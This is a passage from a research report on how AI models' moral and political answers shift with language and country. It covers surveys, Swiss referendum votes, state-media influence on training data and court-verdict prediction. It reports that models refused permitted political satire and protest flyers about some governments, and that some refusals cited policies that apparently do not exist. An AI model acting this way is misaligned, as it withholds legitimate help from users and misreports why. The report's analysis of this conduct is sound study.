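Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much a different translation might matter by swapping near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain a substantial part of the language effect, though probably not all of it. They also had three people rate passages in four of the languages. The human ratings matched the software's only moderately for single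 passages, but better when averaged over a topic.

The researchers used the same passages to measure hedging, meaning caveats, expressions of doubt and opposing arguments. Models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it, by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap appeared in all 16 languages, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 points. It was widest in English and German and narrow in Japanese and Swahili. Models also refused to argue against a position almost three times as often as they refused to argue for it, although three of the eleven models accounted for most refusals.

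An AI model graded the hedging and no person checked its grades, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The topics also did not include assisted dying. If the same pattern holds there, an English-speaking student would get more reservations in an essay against legalisation than in one in favour, while a Japanese-speaking student would get two essays that differ less in this respect.

### One country voting in four languages

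Swiss referendums let researchers change the language of a question without changing the country. Before each federal referendum, the government sends voters an official booklet, published in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading models the summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Using the official texts avoids most of the problems of machine translation, and each proposal would have the same legal effect on every reader.

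| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Four other models gave the same vote in every language on 77% to 83% of the proposals. Mistral's result in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers because the model refused the rest. But Mistral also voted yes twice as often in Italian as in French.

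GPT-5.4 may have been nearly perfectly consistent across languages because it had learned the real results from news reports and could repeat them in any language. Its votes matched the real outcome on 98% of the proposals. Barmettler compared accuracy on votes held before and after each model's release, where the release date was known, and found no significant drop. But few votes came after the releases, so memory may still have helped.

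German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss people often vote differently on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. Someone who thinks chatbots should answer according to community values might therefore want their German and French answers to differ in the same way. Barmettler compared the gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons on each proposal with the gap between the models' German and French answers. If the models had followed the two communities, the correlation should have been clearly positive, but it was −0.23, which is not statistically significant.

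Barmettler's test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so a null result was quite likely even if a modest match existed. But the estimate was negative and, by a standard approximation, is compatible with true correlations from about −0.5 to just above zero, so a useful match is unlikely. The models that changed their votes with the language mostly did not move toward the views of the people who speak it.

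Language also affected whether a model voted at all. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short questions in German and 54% of those in Romansh, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison of votes. When given the whole German booklet instead of the summary, it refused 13%.

### Why the answers shift

A model might answer differently in Hindi because it has learned the values of Hindi speakers, or because it understands Hindi less well. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tried to separate these explanations by testing 13 open-weight models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some of the dilemmas came with American or Chinese judgements and had to be translated. One dataset, UniMoral, had human judgements in all six languages, so the researchers could compare the models' answers in Hindi, for example, with the judgements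 of Hindi speakers.

The models in this comparison did best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1, followed by Spanish at 0.63, Chinese at 0.62, Russian at 0.57, Arabic at 0.47 and Hindi at 0.32. These scores should have been about equal if models learned a community's values along with its language. When the dilemmas and judgements came from China, the models did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

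The score for Hindi is so low that failure at the task is a plausible explanation. A model that always gave the same answer on an evenly divided yes-or-no task would score about 0.33. The dilemmas may also have been harder in some languages, or the people judging them may have disagreed more. Still, these results fit weaker ability in some languages better than successful adaptation to local values.

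Farid and colleagues then examined the explanations that one of the better models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, gave for its judgements. Another model labelled the ethical theory behind each explanation, and an expert checked 40 of the labels. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in five of the six languages, but in Hindi, reasoning from duties was more common. The judgements therefore varied more between languages than the style of reasoning did.

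UniMoral also records how much the people who judged the dilemmas hold moral values such as caring for others and respecting authority. Farid and colleagues tested whether these values predicted the models' choices. Care for others did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and none of the values did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. A model can evidently write fluent Arabic without giving weight to the values these Arabic speakers hold.

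The last part of the study traced answers back to training text using OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. Software searched the data for phrases that also appeared in the model's answers. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched word for word, and the share was similarly low in other languages. When the matching text came from an identifiable web page, the page was usually in the language of the answer (89% of cases for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). The model therefore seems to take its phrases largely from text in the language of the answer, while reasoning in much the same way across languages. However, a matching phrase does not show that a page caused a judgement, and OLMo 2 is mainly an English model.

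If weak language skills cause the shifts, better models should be more consistent across languages. The Swiss votes fit that prediction, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their answers least. But on the human rights scenarios, Samway and colleagues compared small and large versions of three model families and found no steady relationship between size and the effect of language. Many of the models in *Clash of Languages* were cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models shift less when they write freely.

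### Comparing models with surveys of each country

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries how justifiable various acts are, including euthanasia, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers usually rescale the averages to run from −1 (never) to 1 (always).

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared small models with these averages for 55 countries. They compared the probability each model gave to sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with the probability it gave to the same sentence with "never". They repeated this with other pairs of words, such as "ethical" and "unethical", and averaged the differences. Across the 19 acts in the survey, people's average rating was −0.58, while the models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The table shows the figures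 for euthanasia, where the variance measures how much countries differ.

| | Average | Variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | −0.43 | 0.126 |
| Qwen 0.5B | −0.12 | 0.031 |
| OPT-125M | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.26 | 0.013 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.48 | 0.008 |
| BLOOM | 0.71 | 0.006 |

Every model rated euthanasia more acceptable than people do and understated the disagreement between countries. In the survey, only sex before marriage and homosexuality divided countries more than euthanasia did. BLOOM's scores imply that people in nearly all countries find euthanasia acceptable, but in most of them the average person leans against it.

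These are some of the oldest and smallest models that researchers still test, and all have fewer than a billion parameters. The method also makes the comparison of averages less reliable. A model may assign a higher probability to "always justifiable" simply because the phrase is more common in its training text. Because the probabilities and the survey answers have no common unit, the difference in variance depends partly on how the researchers scaled them.

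The models also did badly on a test that doesn't depend on scale. When Mohammadi and colleagues asked them whether people in two countries held similar or different views on an act, accuracy stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* that newer models do much better. They correlated models' scores with people's answers across every pairing of a country and an act. The answers came from the World Values Survey and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, which asked people in 39 countries whether eight behaviours were morally acceptable.

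| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | −0.41 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Llama 2 is far larger than Gemma 9B but did much worse, so size alone does not explain the improvement. The models with the highest correlations had all been trained to follow instructions. Part of GPT-4o's advantage may come from how it was tested. For other models, the researchers used probabilities that OpenAI does not release for GPT-4o, so they asked GPT-4o directly for a number between −1 and 1.

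A correlation of 0.50 is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model can distinguish between countries' views. The calculation combines differences between acts with differences between countries. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing and are more tolerant of divorce, so a model that had learned this but gave every country identical scores would still have a positive correlation. Researchers need to compare countries one act at a time to find out whether a model can tell Belgium's views on euthanasia from Italy's.

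Averaged over all the models, scores for euthanasia differed from the survey's figures by 0.38, one of the smallest errors for any act. The largest was 0.95, for political violence. But countries' own scores for euthanasia typically differ from the worldwide average by about 0.35, the square root of the variance in the earlier table. By this rough test, giving every country the worldwide average would have produced a slightly smaller error than using the models. The 0.38 average includes the old, weak models, and GPT-4o may well do better.

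The survey figures in both papers have a small flaw. The researchers recorded "don't know" as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which lowers a country's average if the zeros are included. If 5% of people answered "don't know", the effect on the euthanasia figure would be about 0.04, far too small to explain the gaps in the first study.

### How a model rearranges countries

In both of those studies the researchers named the country and asked in English. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, instead varied the language and did not use the country's name to prompt the model. They gave GPT-4o mini questions from the World Values Survey and a similar European survey in the languages interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers.

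For a country with several languages, the score was an average of the model's answers in each language, weighted by that language's share of the country's questionnaires. If 70% of the questionnaires were in German and 30% in French, and the model rated euthanasia 6 in German and 8 in French, the country's score would be 6.6, although users there would get a 6 in German or an 8 in French.

The researchers then measured how far apart any two countries are. With a and b as the two countries' ratings of each act, and n as the number of acts, the distance is:

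D = √(Σ(a − b)² / n)

Suppose people in one country rate euthanasia 7 and divorce 8, and people in another rate them 3 and 6. The differences are 4 and 2, so the root-mean-square distance between the countries is √((4² + 2²)/2), or about 3.2. If the model gives 6 and 7 for the first country and 5 and 7 for the second, the distance falls to about 0.7, and the two countries look far more alike than they are.

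The model's answers shrank many of the distances between the moral views of Western and non-Western countries. Distances within each group tended to grow slightly, except between countries that share a language. The answers matched surveys most closely for English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues conclude that asking in a country's language does not preserve the differences between countries' moral views.

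Some of the shrinkage follows from the design. Two countries where everyone speaks Spanish receive nearly the same questions in the same language, with nothing to indicate which country the model should answer for. Their scores can differ only by chance or because of small differences in the questionnaires, however much their people disagree. This does not explain why the scores of countries with different languages also moved closer together.

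Euthanasia belongs to a group of "personal and bioethical" questions, along with abortion, divorce, homosexuality and casual sex. On these questions, the model's answers clustered around values typical of Western countries, and its largest errors were for countries outside the West. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter than people in those countries. That is hard to reconcile with the clustering, because Western publics are generally more permissive on these subjects. They also interpret negative deviations in opposite ways for different groups of questions. The finding that the model's answers vary too little between countries is therefore more reliable than the finding about whether they are too strict or too permissive.

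Other subjects followed different patterns. The model condemned cheating on taxes and taking bribes in every language, more strongly than people do. On political violence, it tended to be more permissive than people and exaggerated the differences between countries. A single score for cultural fit would hide these patterns. The researchers tested only one model, which is now old.

Amayuelas and colleagues cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which found that models matched a culture more closely when asked in its dominant language. But when Amayuelas and colleagues compared their own neutral points with the World Values Survey, none of 11 topics showed a significant match. With 16 languages, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a weaker one.

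### A language is not a jurisdiction

The language of a question doesn't reliably identify the jurisdiction it comes from. A question in Spanish about ending a pregnancy could come from Madrid, where abortion is available on request early in pregnancy, or from San Salvador, where the law bans it without exception. Article 115 of the Swiss criminal code applies whether someone reads it in Italian or German, and the English Suicide Act also applies to people in England who write in Polish.

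Whether an answer should vary therefore depends on what the question is about. The course of motor neurone disease does not change with the language, so if a chatbot gives the son and the grandmother different survival times, it has misinformed at least one of them. The law on helping the father depends on the place, so the chatbot should describe the same law in Polish and in English. The name of a local hospice also depends on the place. Differences in style or examples are harmless. Amayuelas and colleagues mention that an article on public transport might reasonably discuss different institutions in Portuguese and in Chinese.

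The moral question is the only one on which the competing views disagree about whether the answer should vary. Someone who wants AI to apply the same human rights everywhere has no reason to accept a different verdict in Polish, and neither does someone who wants it to follow local law. A system that takes no side could describe a different range of opinions to people in Warsaw than to people in London, but both members of this family are in London, so their location gives it no reason to answer them differently.

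The language of a question could justify a different answer only under the view that AI should answer by the values of the user's community. Even then, language is a poor guide, because the grandmother may belong to several communities that disagree. If a system infers a Polish perspective from the language of her message, she has no say in that choice and no way of knowing that her grandson got a different answer.

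Language is some evidence of location. Most people who write in Hungarian live in Hungary, so a system that assumes Hungarian law applies will usually be right. But it will be wrong about Hungarian speakers in Romania and Slovakia, and about anyone who has emigrated. English and Spanish are spoken in so many countries that guessing a user's location from them is nearly useless, so the system would do better to ask where the user is, as Wang and Suresh recommend.

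Existing research cannot fully separate the effect of language from the effect of country. Vicario and colleagues varied the language without naming the country. Mohammadi and colleagues named the country but asked only in English. Barmettler came closest by keeping the country the same, but did not include a second country for comparison.

A better experiment would vary the language and the user's stated country together. Researchers could ask about assisted dying in English, French and Spanish, and in each language say that the user lives in England, Belgium or El Salvador, or give no location. Native speakers should write or check all twelve versions of each question. If answers changed with the stated country but not with the language, the model would be adapting to the place, and researchers could check its legal answers against the statutes and its moral answers against surveys. If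 the model gave a user in England different verdicts in English and French, neither English law nor English opinion could justify the difference.

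## Whether one country's speech restrictions reach users elsewhere

The subject of a question, like its language, can bring another country's politics into the answer. Insulting the Thai king is a crime in Thailand but not in Australia. If a chatbot refuses to help someone in Brisbane mock him, it is in effect applying the Thai restriction in Australia.

### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

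In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested whether one country's speech restrictions affect what AI models write for users elsewhere, and it published the results in July. It sent English prompts from Australia to ten commercial models, which ran mostly on servers in the United States. One prompt said there was a protest in a named country and asked for a flyer critiquing its leader or government. Another asked for a satirical limerick. The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). With four targets per country and five repeats, the Board sent up to 4,000 requests.

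The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 45% for China. After adjusting for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten countries are too few to measure its size well.

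The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows how often eight of them refused to write the flyers and limericks.

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
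| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand.

A country's speech law does not always predict whether a model will refuse a request. Taiwan is permissive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. Turkey enforces its speech restrictions, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan by name.

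Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and Llama 4 Maverick is a Meta model. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and the results are not favorable to Llama.

The Board warns that people planning a protest in Brisbane about events in China might get less help from these models. Its test did not cover that situation, because the flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned and did not say where the user was. A model could have assumed the user was in Bangkok and about to break Thai law. The limerick is a cleaner test because it involves no protest, but the headline rates combine the two requests, and most models refused flyers more often than limericks. The Board also used few prompts, all in English, and tested the underlying models directly rather than the chatbot apps people use. It says it cannot determine the causes.

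### Opinions, violent satire and the reasons models gave

Three more prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a government. Models declined these requests 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive countries. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in permissive countries, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities in restrictive ones.

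These results are compatible if the models treated protest in restrictive countries as dangerous. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting there, 57% came with reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of 145 such answers about permissive countries. Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models account for most of the difference in advice. Safety is a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek-V3.2's opinions on China, because all 60 favoured the authorities.

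The country made little difference to refusals when the Board asked for satire depicting violence against leaders or arguments justifying such violence. Models refused 94% of these requests for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast was the exception, refusing 61% for permissive countries and 89% for restrictive ones.

Models often gave reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write against Erdoğan on the grounds that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", although it had written against Trump every time. As far as the Board could tell, some of the policies that models cited did not exist, so it treats these explanations as clues rather than reliable accounts of why a model refused.

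### How state media can change a model's answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a government can influence models it does not regulate. The government controls the country's media, text from those media spreads across the internet, and developers collect that text for training. The researchers support this account with six studies, five of them about China.

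The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for wording from newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and from an official study app. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) shared long passages with this material, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of the material.

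Companies do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore probably included the state media text.

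In the third study, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2, a Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data, on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After 64,000, the model called China a democratic country, while the original had called it autocratic. The other texts had a similar but weaker effect.

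This experiment is the study's causal evidence that state-scripted text can change a model's answers. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models, because the added articles came late in training, when text tends to have more influence.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants found GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance. With language models as judges, the figures for China were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern in questions from real users.

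The researchers changed only the language, so these audits show that language affects the answers, but not that state media is the reason. Nobody could remove state media from the commercial models' training data and ask again. Another possible reason is that ordinary Chinese writers describe China more warmly than English-speaking writers do.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The less free a country's press was, the more models' answers in the local language tended to favour the government compared with their answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many other ways, including wealth and how much text they put online. The researchers did rule out that models are simply more positive in those languages, because questions about the United States and China did not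 produce the same pattern.

Companies have since retired most of the models in these audits, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. Across current models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. The researchers have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence the models. Waight and colleagues disclose on their companion website that several of them have financial or professional ties to AI companies.

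### Why a model might refuse

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes refusals made for safety reasons from censorship caused by political filtering. A user who reads "I can't help with that" cannot tell which of the two caused the refusal. The Board's results could come from training text, caution about the user's safety, company policy or compliance with the law.

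A later test on newer models helps compare these explanations. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing about a policy, and changed only the place in each. The US models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Developer's country | Refusals: China | Refusals: foreign democracies | Refusals: invented places |
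|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |

State media in the training text does not explain the American models' refusals well. The Board asked its questions in English, where Chinese state media should have less influence, and the models did not generally take Beijing's side. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for flyers against Xi but advised against supporting the Communist Party, citing human rights abuses. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test on the Chinese models in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and foreign democracies shrank from about 62 to 20 percentage points. If Chinese-language text caused the refusals, the gap should probably have grown. It shrank partly because the models more often deflected requests in Chinese instead of refusing them outright, but counting deflections did not remove the difference.

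Text from free countries might also make a model cautious. English-language newspapers report on people jailed for insulting the Thai king, and a model could learn from those reports to treat the subject as dangerous.

Caution about the user's safety fits more of the evidence. The American models in the later test refused 15.0% of requests to organise other people but only 0.5% of requests for solo research or writing, and organising is usually riskier. The higher refusal rate the Board found for flyers also fits. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for flyers against Taiwan's president, whom people can criticise without legal penalty. Perhaps the model had learned to be careful about anything connected with China.

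Company policy could explain why GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often for both groups of countries. A single Google policy would less easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the time for restrictive countries and Gemini 3 Flash never did. All six companies in the Board's test tell their users not to break local laws. If a developer trained a model on that rule without specifying whose law counts, the model might learn to avoid anything illegal somewhere.

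The case for legal compliance is strongest for Chinese developers, whose government requires them to restrict political content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, and the five American models refused at most 2.8%. The developer's country made more difference than the language of the question, and the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was the only one of the four that predated China's 2023 rules. Pan and Xu stress that the evidence is observational and that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low refusal rate.

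*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave accurate, detailed answers to 32 sensitive questions in English but refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese. Its English answers show that it had the information, so a gap in its training text cannot explain the refusals.

Thai law gives an American company much less reason to refuse a user in Australia. A company that also sells its model in Thailand might still prefer one cautious version for every market.

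### What this means for local law and for one standard

If local law means the law where the user is, a system should write the limerick for someone in Brisbane. If it means the law where the act takes place, Thai law covers a flyer for a protest in Bangkok, and the system should refuse to write it unless its developer makes an exception for unjust laws.

None of these studies covered assisted dying, but a model could make the same error there and refuse to help a family in Zurich because of other countries' laws.

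The UN's Guiding Principle 23 asks companies to try to honour a single human rights standard even when local law conflicts with it. Under that standard, a system should be willing to criticise all ten governments. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash met the standard for flyers and limericks, but they also complied with more than a quarter of the requests for violent material, far more than most models. Equal treatment is not enough to protect political speech, since GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of countries alike but still refused nearly a quarter of the requests for criticism.

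Neither view deals easily with the slant that Waight and colleagues found. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. A system could obey the law everywhere and still give both answers. Someone who wants one standard would object to the difference, but giving the same answer in every language would not remove the slant if that answer also came from a government's account.

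Tang quotes the misinformation researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who suggests that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of a state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Removing duplicate pages would not be enough, because CulturaX had already been deduplicated.

Developers have said little about either study. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Board member Nicolas Suzor, who helped lead the Board's research, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checks, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects. OpenAI has promised to tell users when something has been removed from an answer because of local law, but this would not cover a restriction that a model had picked up by accident.

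### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether a model refuses out of caution about the user or because of the subject by varying the locations of the user and the protest independently. They would request the same flyer against the Thai king for a protest in Bangkok and for one in Brisbane, stating each time where the user lives. If refusals fell when the user and the protest were both in Brisbane, concern for the user's safety would be a likely cause. If not, the model would probably be reacting to the subject.

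Testing a model with an invented country would help isolate the effect of the law, since the model cannot have read news reports about that country's king. Half the prompts would mention a law against insulting him, and all would say that the user lives abroad and has no ties to the country. If the model refused more often when the prompt mentioned the law, it would be applying a foreign law to someone whom that law does not bind.

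Researchers should also vary how provocative the wording is. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however they were framed, which suggests political filtering. It also found that Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording became more intense, which suggests general caution.

To test the role of training text, researchers could train two small models from scratch, identical except that one corpus contains state media, and then use the same method to teach both to answer questions. If the model trained on state media refused to write the flyers and the other model wrote them, the text would be the cause. Researchers could also compare a commercial model before and after its developer trained it to answer questions, to see whether that training introduced the difference between countries.

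These experiments would still not show whether a government had asked a company to change its model. Researchers would need the company's records of government requests and its instructions to the people who trained the model to find that out.

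## Whether verdicts can be forecast

Forecastability is how well a person can predict an AI system's verdict before asking for it. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to write a flyer against the Thai king, or a letter to a Swiss assisted-dying clinic, would like to know beforehand whether it will agree. Researchers have worked much more on getting systems to predict court decisions, but a model that does this well could still give verdicts of its own that nobody could foresee.

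Two proposals depend on predicting how courts will rule. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent should follow the law as it predicts a court would apply it. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose a system that would discard any plan it predicts a human rights court would condemn. If the predictions are poor, the agent will break the law by mistake and the system will approve plans that violate rights.

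### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a simple program on the words and short phrases in 584 judgments on torture, fair trials and private life, with the outcomes removed (*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, 2016). Half of the judgments had found a violation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 79% of the time. Later researchers reached 82% with neural networks and about 11,000 cases, according to *The Judge Variable* (2025).

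The main objection is that the judges wrote the text after the case was over. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might describe the facts in a way that suits its conclusion. They thought the effect was limited, because the Court mostly relies on national courts' findings and the parties rarely dispute its account. But their text also included some of the Court's legal reasoning, which can reveal the result.

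*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) uses documents written before the judgment. When the European Court of Human Rights takes up an application, it often sends the government a summary of the applicant's account, years before it rules. The researchers trained three programs on these summaries, then trained them again on the facts as stated in the final judgments of the same cases. The table shows the best program's F-score, a measure of accuracy that weights both outcomes equally and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

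| Year of judgment | Using facts from the judgment | Using the earlier summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the result for 2020. In the other years, hindsight probably accounts for part of the gap, but the summaries also contain only the applicant's side. Programs also do worse on cases later than those they were trained on. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, accuracy on three articles of the Convention averaged 77% when training and test cases came from the same years, but fell to between 58% and 68% when the test cases were later.

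*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 used information available before the decision, and of those that worked from text, only one was right more than 70% of the time.

All these figures also leave out most applicants. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. A new application would therefore most likely end without the judges considering its merits, and a program trained only on judgments cannot learn to predict that outcome.

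### What newer models have added

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict the Court's rulings from the facts of 22 recent cases on freedom of expression. The model was right in 82% of cases with minimal instructions and in 77% when it followed an expert's step-by-step method. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched the model's accuracy with the expert's method and got only one fewer case right than the model with minimal instructions. With only 22 cases, the 82% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

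Law students rated the reasoning higher when GPT-5.4 used the expert's method, but better reasoning was not associated with more accurate predictions. In one case, the Court accepted restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Türkiye because staff could not reasonably check so many loose pages for hidden messages, a practical point that GPT-5.4 missed.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much giveaway wording helps predict verdicts. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. A language model marked 200 of 5,000 three-word phrases, including "respondents failed to", as likely to reveal the result. A program trained on those 200 phrases alone predicted results better than doctoral students in employment law who had read the same case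 summaries.

Removing the phrases and retraining reduced accuracy very little, so Watson and colleagues conclude that the texts also contain legitimate clues. That conclusion is less secure than the finding about giveaway phrases. A law professor who classified a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the model on only 53% of them, so other giveaways may have stayed in the text.

A language model may also remember the result. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model asked to predict a US appeal as if the ruling were still two weeks away. It gave a probability of 0 to an outcome that did not happen, but all five claims behind its prediction described the actual decision. When a checking system made it replace those claims, the probability rose to 15%. Such recall may not be common. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen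 in training, though only two of its models had training that ended early enough for a clean comparison.

### Why assisted dying is harder to predict

The European Court of Human Rights usually finds a violation, but it has rarely done so in its few cases on assisted dying. It found none in *Pretty*, *Haas*, *Lings* or *Karsai*, and the one it found in *Mortier* concerned only how Belgium reviewed the death afterwards. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 77% of freedom of expression cases but in only one of these five. Always predicting no violation would have worked better here, but it could start to fail if enough countries legalise assisted dying and the margin of appreciation narrows.

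Legislation is a bigger problem because past rulings are little help in predicting a vote in parliament. A program trained on English judgments could not have estimated how close the Commons vote on assisted dying would be in September 2026. If the bill had become law, the program would have kept applying rulings that no longer settled the question.

Models have had trouble even with legal changes that courts make themselves. According to *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), the best models tested were only about 80% accurate at identifying overruled precedents in modern cases, and less accurate in older ones.

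### The limit that chance sets

To test whether anyone can forecast an AI system, researchers can ask people for a probability, such as 70% that the system will answer "permitted", and then put the question to the system. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast, f, and the result, o, which is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance that the system answers "permitted" scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

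Suppose the system answers "permitted" with probability p each time it receives the same message. The expected score is then:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

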